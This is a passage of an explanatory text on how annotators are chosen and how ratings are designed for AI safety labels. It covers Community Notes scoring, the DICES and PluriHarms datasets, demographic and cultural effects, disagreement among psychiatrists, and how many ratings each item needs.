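The result is not evidence that the people who labelled the facts were biased. The models may have learned to link truth with one side's language from ordinary text, before this training. Another language model wrote the political statements, and may have written one side's more convincingly. The test also differs from the training, because political statements are often opinions about what a government should do, which a fact-checker would call unevaluable. A reward model has to score every statement, so it scores an opinion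 on the death penalty using whatever it learned from science questions. Developers who train for truth should run matched political statements through the reward model before using it.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version, then called Birdwatch, recommended notes that 84% of raters found helpful, which left it open to coordinated voting. Wojcik and colleagues replaced this rule with a formula that predicts the rating *r* that rater *u* will give note *n*:

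$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is the rater's leniency. The numbers *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the approval that the raters' leniency and viewpoints do not explain. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if *i<sub>n</sub>* is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

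The viewpoint term can represent a rater who is generous to one side's notes and harsh to the other's, which the single threshold in the Rasch model cannot do.

Suppose that *μ* is 0.3, that no rater is unusually lenient (*i<sub>u</sub>* = 0), and that *f<sub>u</sub>* is −1 for raters on the left and 1 for raters on the right. Two notes get 20 ratings each:

| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Overall | *f<sub>n</sub>* | *i<sub>n</sub>* |
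|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note Q | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.6 |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule. Under the formula, viewpoint accounts for part of the left's approval of note P (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1) and for the right's disapproval (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0). That leaves P with an *i<sub>n</sub>* of only 0.2, so X would show Q but not P.

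The real system also pulls *i<sub>n</sub>* towards zero when a note has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine neutral ratings. In the example, this lowers Q's score from 0.6 to 0.41, just above the 0.40 threshold. With the same approval from only 10 raters, Q would score 0.32 and have to wait for more ratings. Of the roughly 530,000 waiting notes that fail only this threshold, a third would pass if they got enough further ratings of the same quality. The penalty also complicates comparisons between writers. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of model-written notes counted as helpful, compared with 18% of human ones, but the model's notes appeared later and received fewer ratings.

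A high *i<sub>n</sub>* means that people on both sides found a note helpful, not that the note is true. Both sides can share a misconception, and a correct note that one side rejects will stay hidden. The results seem good where researchers have checked them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appeared. The formula also accounts for only one division between people, because X keeps the viewpoint scale one-dimensional to avoid overfitting (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). If the people who object to a note are a minority within both camps, such as disabled people, the formula may treat their objections as noise.

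Developers have begun to train models on these ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using *i<sub>n</sub>* as the reward for models that write notes, in place of the preferences of a small group of annotators. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, have since built a note-writing system around a version of the company's Grok model trained on data about what people had found helpful. A second model discards drafts that are unlikely to win approval. In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed as helpful. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear by rating them.

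Approval from both sides is a better reward than approval from one, because a note that appeals to only one side won't earn it. It offers less protection against the problem that Wen and colleagues found, since invented evidence can convince people on both the left and the right. The writer's one safeguard is that, for posts with pictures or video, another model compares the post with screenshots of the note's sources. But Miller and colleagues measure success by helpful ratings, views, speed and the volunteers' effort, so we can't tell from their figures whether training made the notes more accurate or only more convincing. To find out, somebody would have to split a sample of the displayed notes into claims and check them against evidence that the writer did not choose.

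## Choosing who labels

When annotators can check a claim against good evidence, who they are should matter little. Judgements of harm and dignity depend more on the annotator's own experience and values, so recruiting different people can change the labels. Platforms such as Prolific make it cheap to select people by demographic group or country. Selecting them by their values or their experience of abuse requires a questionnaire, and selecting them by profession means checking credentials and usually paying more. The value of each kind of selection depends on how much it changes the labels.

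### DICES

The best-known attempt to study this question for chatbots is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It presents DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), built mostly at Google, which contains two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and annotators judged only the chatbot's last reply.

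| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Annotators | 123, all in the United States | 173, of whom 80 in the United States and 93 in India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 (everyone rated everything) | 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Annotators removed for low quality | 19 | 13 |
| Safety labels from experts | Yes | No |

In most datasets, different people label different items, so a group can look strict only because it happened to get worse items. DICES-350 avoids this by giving every annotator the same conversations. This takes a lot of annotator time. A conversation took a median of two minutes, so each annotator spent nearly 12 hours on the task.

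Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit equal numbers for 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnicities. After the quality check, 104 people remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to the youngest age band. Groups of similar size are good for comparisons, but the pooled result doesn't estimate what Americans think unless somebody reweights it.

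The quality check also changed the gender balance, removing 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Grounds for removal included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. The men may have been more careless, or some may sincerely have found nothing unsafe. A project comparing groups should check whom its filter removes.

The safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". An annotator who noticed a product endorsement has the same overall rating as one who thought the reply was life-threatening. The rule also lets occasional mistakes change many overall ratings. With 16 questions, an annotator who wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time, at random, will rate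 about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). About 33% of overall ratings were "unsafe". The answers to the separate questions are public, so anyone reusing DICES can avoid these problems by analysing each question separately.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how recruiting can affect labels. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the White annotators, 36% rated this reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the Black annotators. At those rates, the majority of a three-person panel would rate it unsafe about 30% of the time if all three were White and about 78% of the time if all three were Black. This is one conversation chosen to illustrate the point, though, and with about two dozen people in each group, the true gap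 could be roughly 7 to 60 percentage points.

### Race, gender and age in combination

Homan and colleagues pooled both sets, which gave them 252 annotators and just over 100,000 overall ratings. They fitted several versions of a statistical model that separates the annotator from the conversation. In its simplest form, the tendency of annotator *i* to rate conversation *j* unsafe is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + u_i + v_j + \beta^{\top} x_i$$

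Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the annotator's personal strictness, *v<sub>j</sub>* is how unsafe the conversation looks to everybody, and *x<sub>i</sub>* lists the annotator's race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. More complex versions let these characteristics interact, so that the effect of being a woman can differ between White and South Asian annotators.

Race and gender made a clear difference only in combination. East Asian women had about half the odds of White men of rating a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to object than White annotators of either gender. A project that recruited "Asian women" as one group would have averaged these two tendencies. Homan and colleagues also conclude that younger annotators rated more conversations unsafe, although they report the opposite in one passage of their results, and in the lynching example the oldest annotators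 objected more often than the youngest. Age also made almost no difference in DIVE, so it is a weak basis for planning a recruitment budget.

Some of the most striking figures come from very few people. The chance that an Indigenous annotator would rate a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts had marked benign to 53% for those marked extreme, while for White annotators it rose by 11 points. But DICES has just ten Indigenous annotators, and the category combines peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous annotators with at most a high-school education were about three times as likely as White annotators to object, but the interval around that estimate runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no difference.

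South Asian annotators objected far more often to the conversations in DICES-350 than to those in an earlier round of rating. The increase could have several causes, because DICES-350 had more harmful conversations, different annotators and nobody based in India. When Homan and colleagues used the experts' severity ratings instead, they could no longer be sure that South Asian annotators reacted more strongly to serious harm than White annotators did.

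They nevertheless conclude that demographics play a powerful role, and they recommend recruiting broadly. If money is short, they would have each annotator rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one. Adding demographics and the round of rating to a model with only the annotator and the conversation raises the share of variation in ratings it explains from 58.8% to just 60.4%. This small increase isn't a fair test of whether demographics matter, because each annotator's personal strictness already includes whatever their group contributes to it. A fairer test would be whether demographics help predict the ratings of new annotators.

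### What a group reveals about a person

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran that test on five datasets, including DICES-350. They trained a language model to predict how a particular annotator rated a particular text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number that let the model link the annotator's ratings to each other.

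For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics helped a little and the identification number helped much more. For new annotators, demographics hardly improved on the text alone. The earlier gain came mostly from annotators with a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the test data shared, so the model was apparently using the demographics to recognise individuals. (This is also a warning about privacy, since four ordinary facts can be enough to single out an annotator in a published dataset.)

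An earlier experiment in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion. The researchers built demographic groups into a model of toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, then replaced them with random groups of the same sizes. The model predicted ratings no better with the real groups, where the F1 score for women was 62.25, than with the random ones, where it was 62.41. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of that person's group. However, the model already had examples of each annotator's ratings, and it used one characteristic at a time. The researchers expect groups to matter more when the texts are about those groups.

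These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose that 40% of one group and 50% of another would call reply A, the one about sedating the neighbour's dog, unsafe. If the groups are equally large, membership explains only 1% of the variance in individual labels, so knowing an annotator's group barely helps to predict their answer. Yet a panel of five from the first group will have an "unsafe" majority 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a panel from the second. Anyone recruiting a panel has reason to care about that difference. But hiring one member of a group does not bring in the group's view, because individual labels vary so much within each group.

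On some tasks, even the group averages barely differ. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people choose the preferable action in a series of scenarios, and their choices were consistent across every demographic group recorded, though the task was not about safety. On DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that many rules that seemed unique to one group were different descriptions of judgements that other groups shared.

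### PluriHarms and the 2.3%

Demographics might predict little because they are crude proxies for people's beliefs and experiences. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer list of traits. For each of 5,692 chatbot requests, a language model wrote eleven versions ranging from harmless to unmistakably harmful, and an algorithm selected 150 of these versions. One hundred Americans rated all 150 for harmfulness, from 0 (asking about the weather) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). They also answered questions about their demographics, politics, moral values, empathy and experience of toxicity online.

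| Information used to explain the ratings | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as a risk to children | 27.3% |
| Annotators' traits | 2.3% |
| Annotators' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

A sceptic could conclude that careful recruitment achieves very little, because the prompt matters more than ten times as much as the annotator's traits. Li, Mire and colleagues reply that the study's design limits how much traits could explain. When prompts range from the weather to child trafficking, everyone's ratings rise and fall together, and annotators' traits can't explain this shared variation. It is better to compare the effect of traits with the differences between annotators. If consistent differences in strictness made up 20% of all the variance, for example, traits would explain 2.3 of those 20 percentage points, or more than a tenth.

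The reply's arithmetic is right, but the design has effects in both directions. The target was for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle of the harm range, which leaves less variation between prompts than a typical test set would have. The small number of people is a bigger problem. With 100 annotators, ten traits unrelated to strictness would still appear to explain about a tenth of the differences in it by chance. If strictness accounts for 20% of the total variance, as assumed earlier, that is about 2% of the total. For the 24 predictors in the model with combinations, chance alone would give nearly 5%.

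Li, Mire and colleagues report that most of these predictors are statistically significant. However, their trait models adjust for the prompt but not for the annotator, so they treat 150 ratings by one person as 150 separate pieces of evidence about that person's traits. Their data therefore give only weak support for recruiting by any of the traits they measured.

Data from Li, Mire and colleagues show that people differ in stable ways. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of another 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when it worked from the whole group's average ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues likewise found that a person's past ratings were the most useful information about that person.

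When recruiting annotators, a project could have candidates rate the same items and then choose a panel that covers the range of their judgements. Anyone who picks annotators by their answers can also use the selection to get the labels they want, so the project should set the selection rule before it sees the ratings.

### Experience of abuse, attitudes and values

In PluriHarms, annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own. By contrast, Homan and colleagues cite a much larger study, with 17,280 annotators, in which people who often saw others targeted were less likely to call a post toxic. The studies used different material, which may explain the difference. It may also be that being targeted makes people more sensitive to toxicity, while seeing others targeted makes them less sensitive. Recruiters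 should therefore ask annotators separately whether they have been targeted and how often they have seen others targeted.

Annotators' attitudes can also matter. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarises work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' toxicity ratings were related to their political and linguistic ideologies as well as their race and gender. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues mention a study of sexism in which attitudes directly related to the task were more informative than demographics. For a project on misogyny, a few questions about annotators' attitudes to women may therefore be more useful than a quota of women.

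Selecting annotators by attitude is harder to defend than selecting them by age, because a project that turns away candidates with sexist attitudes has already decided part of what will count as sexist. That may be a good decision, especially for dignity, since people who think little of a group seem to notice fewer attacks on it. But because it affects the labelling standard, it belongs in the published description of the dataset, where outsiders can object to it.

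### Country and culture

Country is easier to record than values, and some researchers use it as a substitute. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reviewed 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about the annotators. They assigned the annotators to cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression.

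In six of the eight datasets, a model that already included demographics predicted ratings slightly better when it also included the annotator's cultural zone. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences between annotators by less than 5% on average, so people from the same zone and demographic group still differed greatly. The largest reduction, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which annotators from each culture rated their own set of images, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the annotators' culture from the effect of the images.

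Here too, groups that differ little on average can disagree about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that only one quadrant would call unsafe. For instance, all five annotators from one quadrant objected to a comment attacking the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from another did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items drew objections from only one quadrant. In DICES-990, 130 of the 990 conversations did, and in 107 of these the objecting quadrant was the one with traditional and survival values. That quadrant consists of the Indian annotators here, who all shared one ethnicity, so DICES-990 can't show whether country or ethnicity made the difference.

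The 10% figure also depends on the method. An item qualifies if the estimated probability that one quadrant alone finds it unsafe is above 50%, and raising that threshold to 70% reduces the share to about 3%. A quadrant needs only three votes to be included. If two of three annotators in one quadrant object and none of three in the only other quadrant does, the item qualifies, though chance could easily produce that split. These items are good candidates for more ratings, but the figure does not mean that a tenth of safety labels are wrong.

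Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual moral values predict labels better than demographics do. They favour culture for practical reasons, because measuring everybody's values is expensive and a person's country is a cheap clue to them. One objection is that this repeats the ecological fallacy with larger groups, since not everyone in a traditional country is traditional. Saakyan and colleagues warn against such generalisations themselves. Asking people directly isn't very expensive either. PluriHarms used only a ten-item questionnaire about values and a twenty-item one about morality. But those answers, condensed into three factors that Li, Mire and colleagues call "weakly interpretable", were among the traits that explained so little. Neither side has yet found a characteristic that predicts an individual's safety judgements well.

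A better reason to recruit by country is that people who live in a place know its languages, laws and history. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026), an essay about religion and annotation, describes six native speakers of Bangla, three Hindu and three Muslim, who rated over 4,000 posts about religious conflict. One post said that the hijab and peace could not go together and that readers had to choose which to ban. A Muslim annotator recognised it as the kind of sentence that has preceded killings. The form covered explicit threats and attacks on named groups, so the rules pushed her towards a score of two or three out of ten. The project had recruited someone with the right knowledge but gave her no way to record it, when even a comment box would have helped.

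For projects that recruit internationally, Saakyan and colleagues recommend asking where a person has lived longest or was born. Current residence can reflect a recent move, and people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the best pay. Balancing the other characteristics within each country also helps. Google Research's *Building AI for the pluralistic society* describes D3CODE, a dataset of offensive language with more than 4,000 annotators from 21 countries, balanced by gender and age. D3CODE was the only one of the eight datasets in which Saakyan and colleagues could detect that demographic effects varied with culture.

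### Whether experts settle it

When ordinary annotators disagree, hiring experts can help with some questions but not others. A vet can say whether the antihistamine in reply A is dangerous for dogs, and no number of crowd workers can replace that knowledge. But the vet has no special authority on whether it is wrong to secretly sedate a neighbour's dog.

In DICES-350, specialists who write Google's rating guidelines also labelled every conversation, so their labels can be compared with the public's. One specialist gave each label and five others verified it. These expert labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on only 4%. In DIVE, by contrast, the trained raters passed many images that the public found harmful. People with expertise in a safety policy apply that policy, which can be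 stricter or more lenient than public opinion. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) compared the same two sets of DICES-350 labels in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, and stress that the verdict can depend on who defines safety as well as on who judges it.

Mental health is a harder test, because the relevant experts have years of training and mistakes can be fatal. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented users in distress. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with a written description for each score. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice examples.

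Their agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation measures roughly what share of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor:

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
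| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The reliability figures for harm may understate how closely the raters agreed. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but elsewhere treat high harm scores as meaning more harm. Psychiatrist C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If 5 is best, C found most replies nearly harmless, and reliability tends to be low when items hardly differ, even if the raters' scores are close together. C would also be the most lenient of the three about harm, whereas Jafari and colleagues suggest C was the strictest.

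The psychiatrists' scores lay on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for replies about suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox because disagreement was greatest where safety matters most. But the difference is modest on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies on hallucinations as about those on suicide. It is safer to conclude that high stakes did not make them agree.

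### Three clinical outlooks

After the rating, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A looked for danger first, asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong in another, and that a chatbot cannot identify who is reading.

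Annotators may disagree about a chatbot reply that gives a user who feels hopeless a helpline number and nothing else. One would probably pass it because it does no harm. Another would mark it down because the user may close the chat. A third would want to know whether this user can safely call a helpline, and whether the chatbot has made its own limits clear. Averaging their scores produces a middling number that represents none of these views.

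The outlooks had their clearest effect on scores for boundaries, or how clearly a reply conveys what a chatbot can't do. C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In the interview, C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

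Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. A simpler explanation is that rater C used a lower part of the scale for almost everything, which can make alpha negative even if nobody ranks the replies in the opposite order.

Jafari and colleagues call the dispute over boundaries an irreducible conflict of values and doubt that more discussion could resolve it. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, that one of them would have to abandon a clinical philosophy to agree, and that there is no correct answer. They also worry that longer calibration would produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

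These are good objections to calling an agreed score the truth, but much of the disagreement over boundaries looks like policy ambiguity. The scale evidently left room for different views on whether an explicit reminder was necessary. All three psychiatrists could presumably agree on whether a reply contains one, and the developer could then decide whether to require it. C could answer that question without giving up a philosophy. The psychiatrists would still disagree about values, including whether such reminders protect users or drive them away, but a score for "boundaries" would no longer hide that disagreement.

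### What three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof, for which three raters are enough. It shows that certified psychiatrists can disagree badly even with a detailed scale and some joint training. A project therefore can't assume that hiring professionals will give it a reliable gold label, and has to measure their agreement separately for each factor.

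Three raters, all trained in the United States, are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. The study also can't show that the outlooks caused the ratings, because each outlook belongs to one person and its effect can't be separated from that person's general strictness. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been finding reasons for habits they had not thought about. Nobody rated a reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. Because no lay people rated the same replies, the study can't show whether psychiatrists agree with each other more or less than other people do.

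Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable. By the usual formula, about 32 of them per reply would raise the reliability of the boundaries score to 0.75. But the average would still depend on how many of the 32 thought like A and how many like C, and whoever recruited them would have determined that mix, perhaps unknowingly.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start and keeping the ratings for each outlook separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose outlook fits its work, though for a general chatbot there is no obvious group to favour. A project could begin to distinguish a shared outlook from one person's strictness or a bad day if it recruited five psychiatrists for each outlook and had them rate 40 of the replies again a month later.

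## Choosing the items and the number of ratings for each

Even a well-recruited panel of annotators with very different values will record little disagreement unless the project chooses items that people can disagree about and has enough people rate each one. The annotators will agree about requests for cake recipes, and they will seem to agree about many harder items if only two or three of them rate each one.

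### Random samples and borderline cases

Suppose a developer has logs of 100,000 chatbot replies and can afford to label 1,000 of them. A random sample will show how common disagreement is, because every reply has the same chance of inclusion. But if people would seriously disagree about only 4% of the replies, the sample will contain about 40 such replies. The sample is large enough to estimate the 4% fairly well, but 40 replies are too few to find out whether people disagree about replies on pets for different reasons than replies on politics.

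To study the causes of disagreement, the developer needs borderline replies. DIVE selected items on which earlier raters had split, and PluriHarms used a model to write milder and more extreme versions of each request. A developer can also train a model to predict disagreement from the text alone, as *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) does for arguments that appeal to values. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variation in ratings. The models did worse on items that split annotators into opposing camps, and often underestimated how divided the annotators were. A project that relies on such predictions will therefore miss some of the items that are most useful for studying value pluralism.

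A set of borderline items can't show how common disagreement is, because the project chose the items for being contested. If it chose them because their first three votes were split, it also needs new votes to measure how contested they are. Some of those splits happened by chance, so counting the same votes again would exaggerate the disagreement.

The developer can get both kinds of evidence by sampling from two groups and weighting the results. Suppose a model flags 5,000 of the 100,000 replies as likely to divide people, and annotators label 500 flagged replies and 500 of the others. They disagree seriously about 200 of the flagged replies (40%) and 10 of the others (2%). The estimate for the whole log is

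$$0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 3.9\%$$

while the unweighted share in the labelled set is 21%. The developer now has 210 contested replies to study instead of about 40. The 10 that the model failed to flag deserve particular attention, because they represent about 1,900 replies in the log, nearly half of all the contested ones.

### Replies that leave something to choose between

In preference comparisons, the project also has to choose the candidate replies. Suppose a chatbot drafts four answers to the question about the neighbour's dog, and all four refuse to help sedate it and suggest talking to the owner. An annotator who would have preferred reply A, which names an antihistamine, can't express that preference. All the annotators will instead choose by tone or length. Their votes may split evenly, which would look like strong disagreement but wouldn't reflect their views on sedating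 pets.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose between four replies to everyday requests. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to express two opposed values and a balance between them. Most requests tested the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression.

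People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies were almost all on the secular and self-expression side. These replies matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

Developers usually generate candidate replies independently of each other, with a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four replies this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that stressed survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since replies can differ a lot in wording while expressing the same values.

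Their solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set. They asked one model to write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". This raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

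They also tested whether the change matters for training. A language model acted as the annotator, always choosing the reply closest to a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With independently drawn candidates, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value better than the originals only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, the figure rose to around 70 to 90% for the methods that retrain the model. The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference only if the candidates differ on it. It did not test whether people would be happier with the trained models, because the same language model chose the replies and scored the results.

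The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators chose among four replies at each turn of a conversation and explained their choice in 44% of cases. In the first turn, three of the replies came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was an ordinary Llama reply. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. The dataset covers general preferences rather than safety, but a safety project could generate its candidate replies the same way.

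Instead of having new replies written, *CommunityBench* (2026) takes its candidates from comments that people posted on Reddit. It chooses comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any that are too close in meaning to one already chosen. But comments that differ in tone may still reflect the same values, since an angry comment and a cheerful one can recommend the same thing.

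Researchers disagree about how similar models' replies are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same request was above 0.8, on a measure where unrelated replies scored 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that any answers to the same request will resemble each other, and that nobody measured how similar human answers would be. It also finds that prompting reliably makes replies more diverse, which supports the approach behind Community Alignment. The objection gives labelling projects a reason to check directly which values the replies express. Replies A and B are both about a dog, a neighbour and a vet or an owner, so a general similarity score could rate them as close even though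 one helps and the other refuses.

Using contrasting replies is a form of deliberate selection and has the same limitation as using a set of borderline items. If 45% of annotators choose the traditional reply from a set designed to include one, that is evidence of their preferences, but it does not show how often they would disagree about the replies the chatbot normally gives.

### What five ratings can show

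Suppose 60% of the annotators who rate reply A call it unsafe. How close this is to the share in the population they came from depends on *K*, the number of ratings. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, and it works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With an observed share *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K} + \frac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{K}}$$

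The last column below shows how many items a budget of 1,000 ratings would cover:

| Ratings per item (*K*) | "Unsafe" votes | 95% interval | Items (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% | 200 |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 100 |
| 40 | 24 | 45% to 74% | 25 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 10 |

With five ratings, the result is compatible with a large majority on either side. Even 40 ratings can't establish that most people find the reply unsafe. A small panel can also miss a minority view. If one person in five objects to a reply, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 52% of the time and five will do so 33% of the time. Forty will almost never all agree.

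But 25 items are too few to draw reliable conclusions about a chatbot. If a fifth of its replies are contested, 25 random replies give an interval of about 9 to 39% for that share, even if the annotators classify every reply correctly. With 200 replies, the interval would narrow to about 15 to 26%, but five ratings per reply are too few to classify each one reliably. The project has to decide whether it needs to know more about individual replies or about the chatbot as a whole.

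### Breadth or depth

If the only aim is to learn which of two safety classifiers is more accurate, one label per item is best. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes/no labels and large enough budgets, treating the majority view of the whole population of annotators as correct.

A simplified version of the argument uses an item that 60% of people would label "unsafe". A single label is correct with probability *q* = 0.6, and a majority vote of three is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.648. If the better classifier is ahead by a true margin *ε*, its expected lead per item on the test set is (2*q* − 1)*ε*. Voting therefore raises the lead from 0.2*ε* to 0.296*ε*, a factor of 1.48. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items increases the lead relative to chance variation by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The factor for a vote of three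 never exceeds 1.5, so labelling more items is always better.

Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and other settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best. The limited evidence from real ratings is consistent with this result. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings based on one rating per document were more stable than rankings based on two ratings for half as many documents.

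Extra labels per item can still help if finding new items is expensive, or if labelling errors favour the worse classifier, for instance because its developers trained it on part of the test set. Single labels also give a misleading accuracy figure. A classifier that always matched the majority view would score only 60% on items that split people 60–40. It would still tend to beat a worse classifier, but nobody could tell from its score that it had matched the majority every time.

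The answer changes if a model should reproduce the spread of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated this case because no public dataset has enough ratings to test it directly. They fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets, mostly of offensive or abusive language, and generated artificial human ratings from them. Model A gave answers from the same distribution as the humans, and model B from a distorted version. The question was how many ratings a test needs to detect that A is better, with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

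For a fixed budget, using as many as 100 ratings per item often gave the best results when the measure was the gap between a model's average rating and the human average. Five to ten per item were usually too few. The total number of ratings needed varied widely. On a Stanford dataset of toxic comments, the smallest sufficient budget was 500 ratings for detecting a badly distorted model and 10,000 for a slightly distorted one. On tweets about Brexit, even 100,000 ratings were not enough to detect the slight distortion. On the Measuring Hate Speech data, 200 ratings, one per item, could be enough to detect a badly distorted model. No single number of ratings suits every project, and each project has to decide how small a difference between models matters to it.

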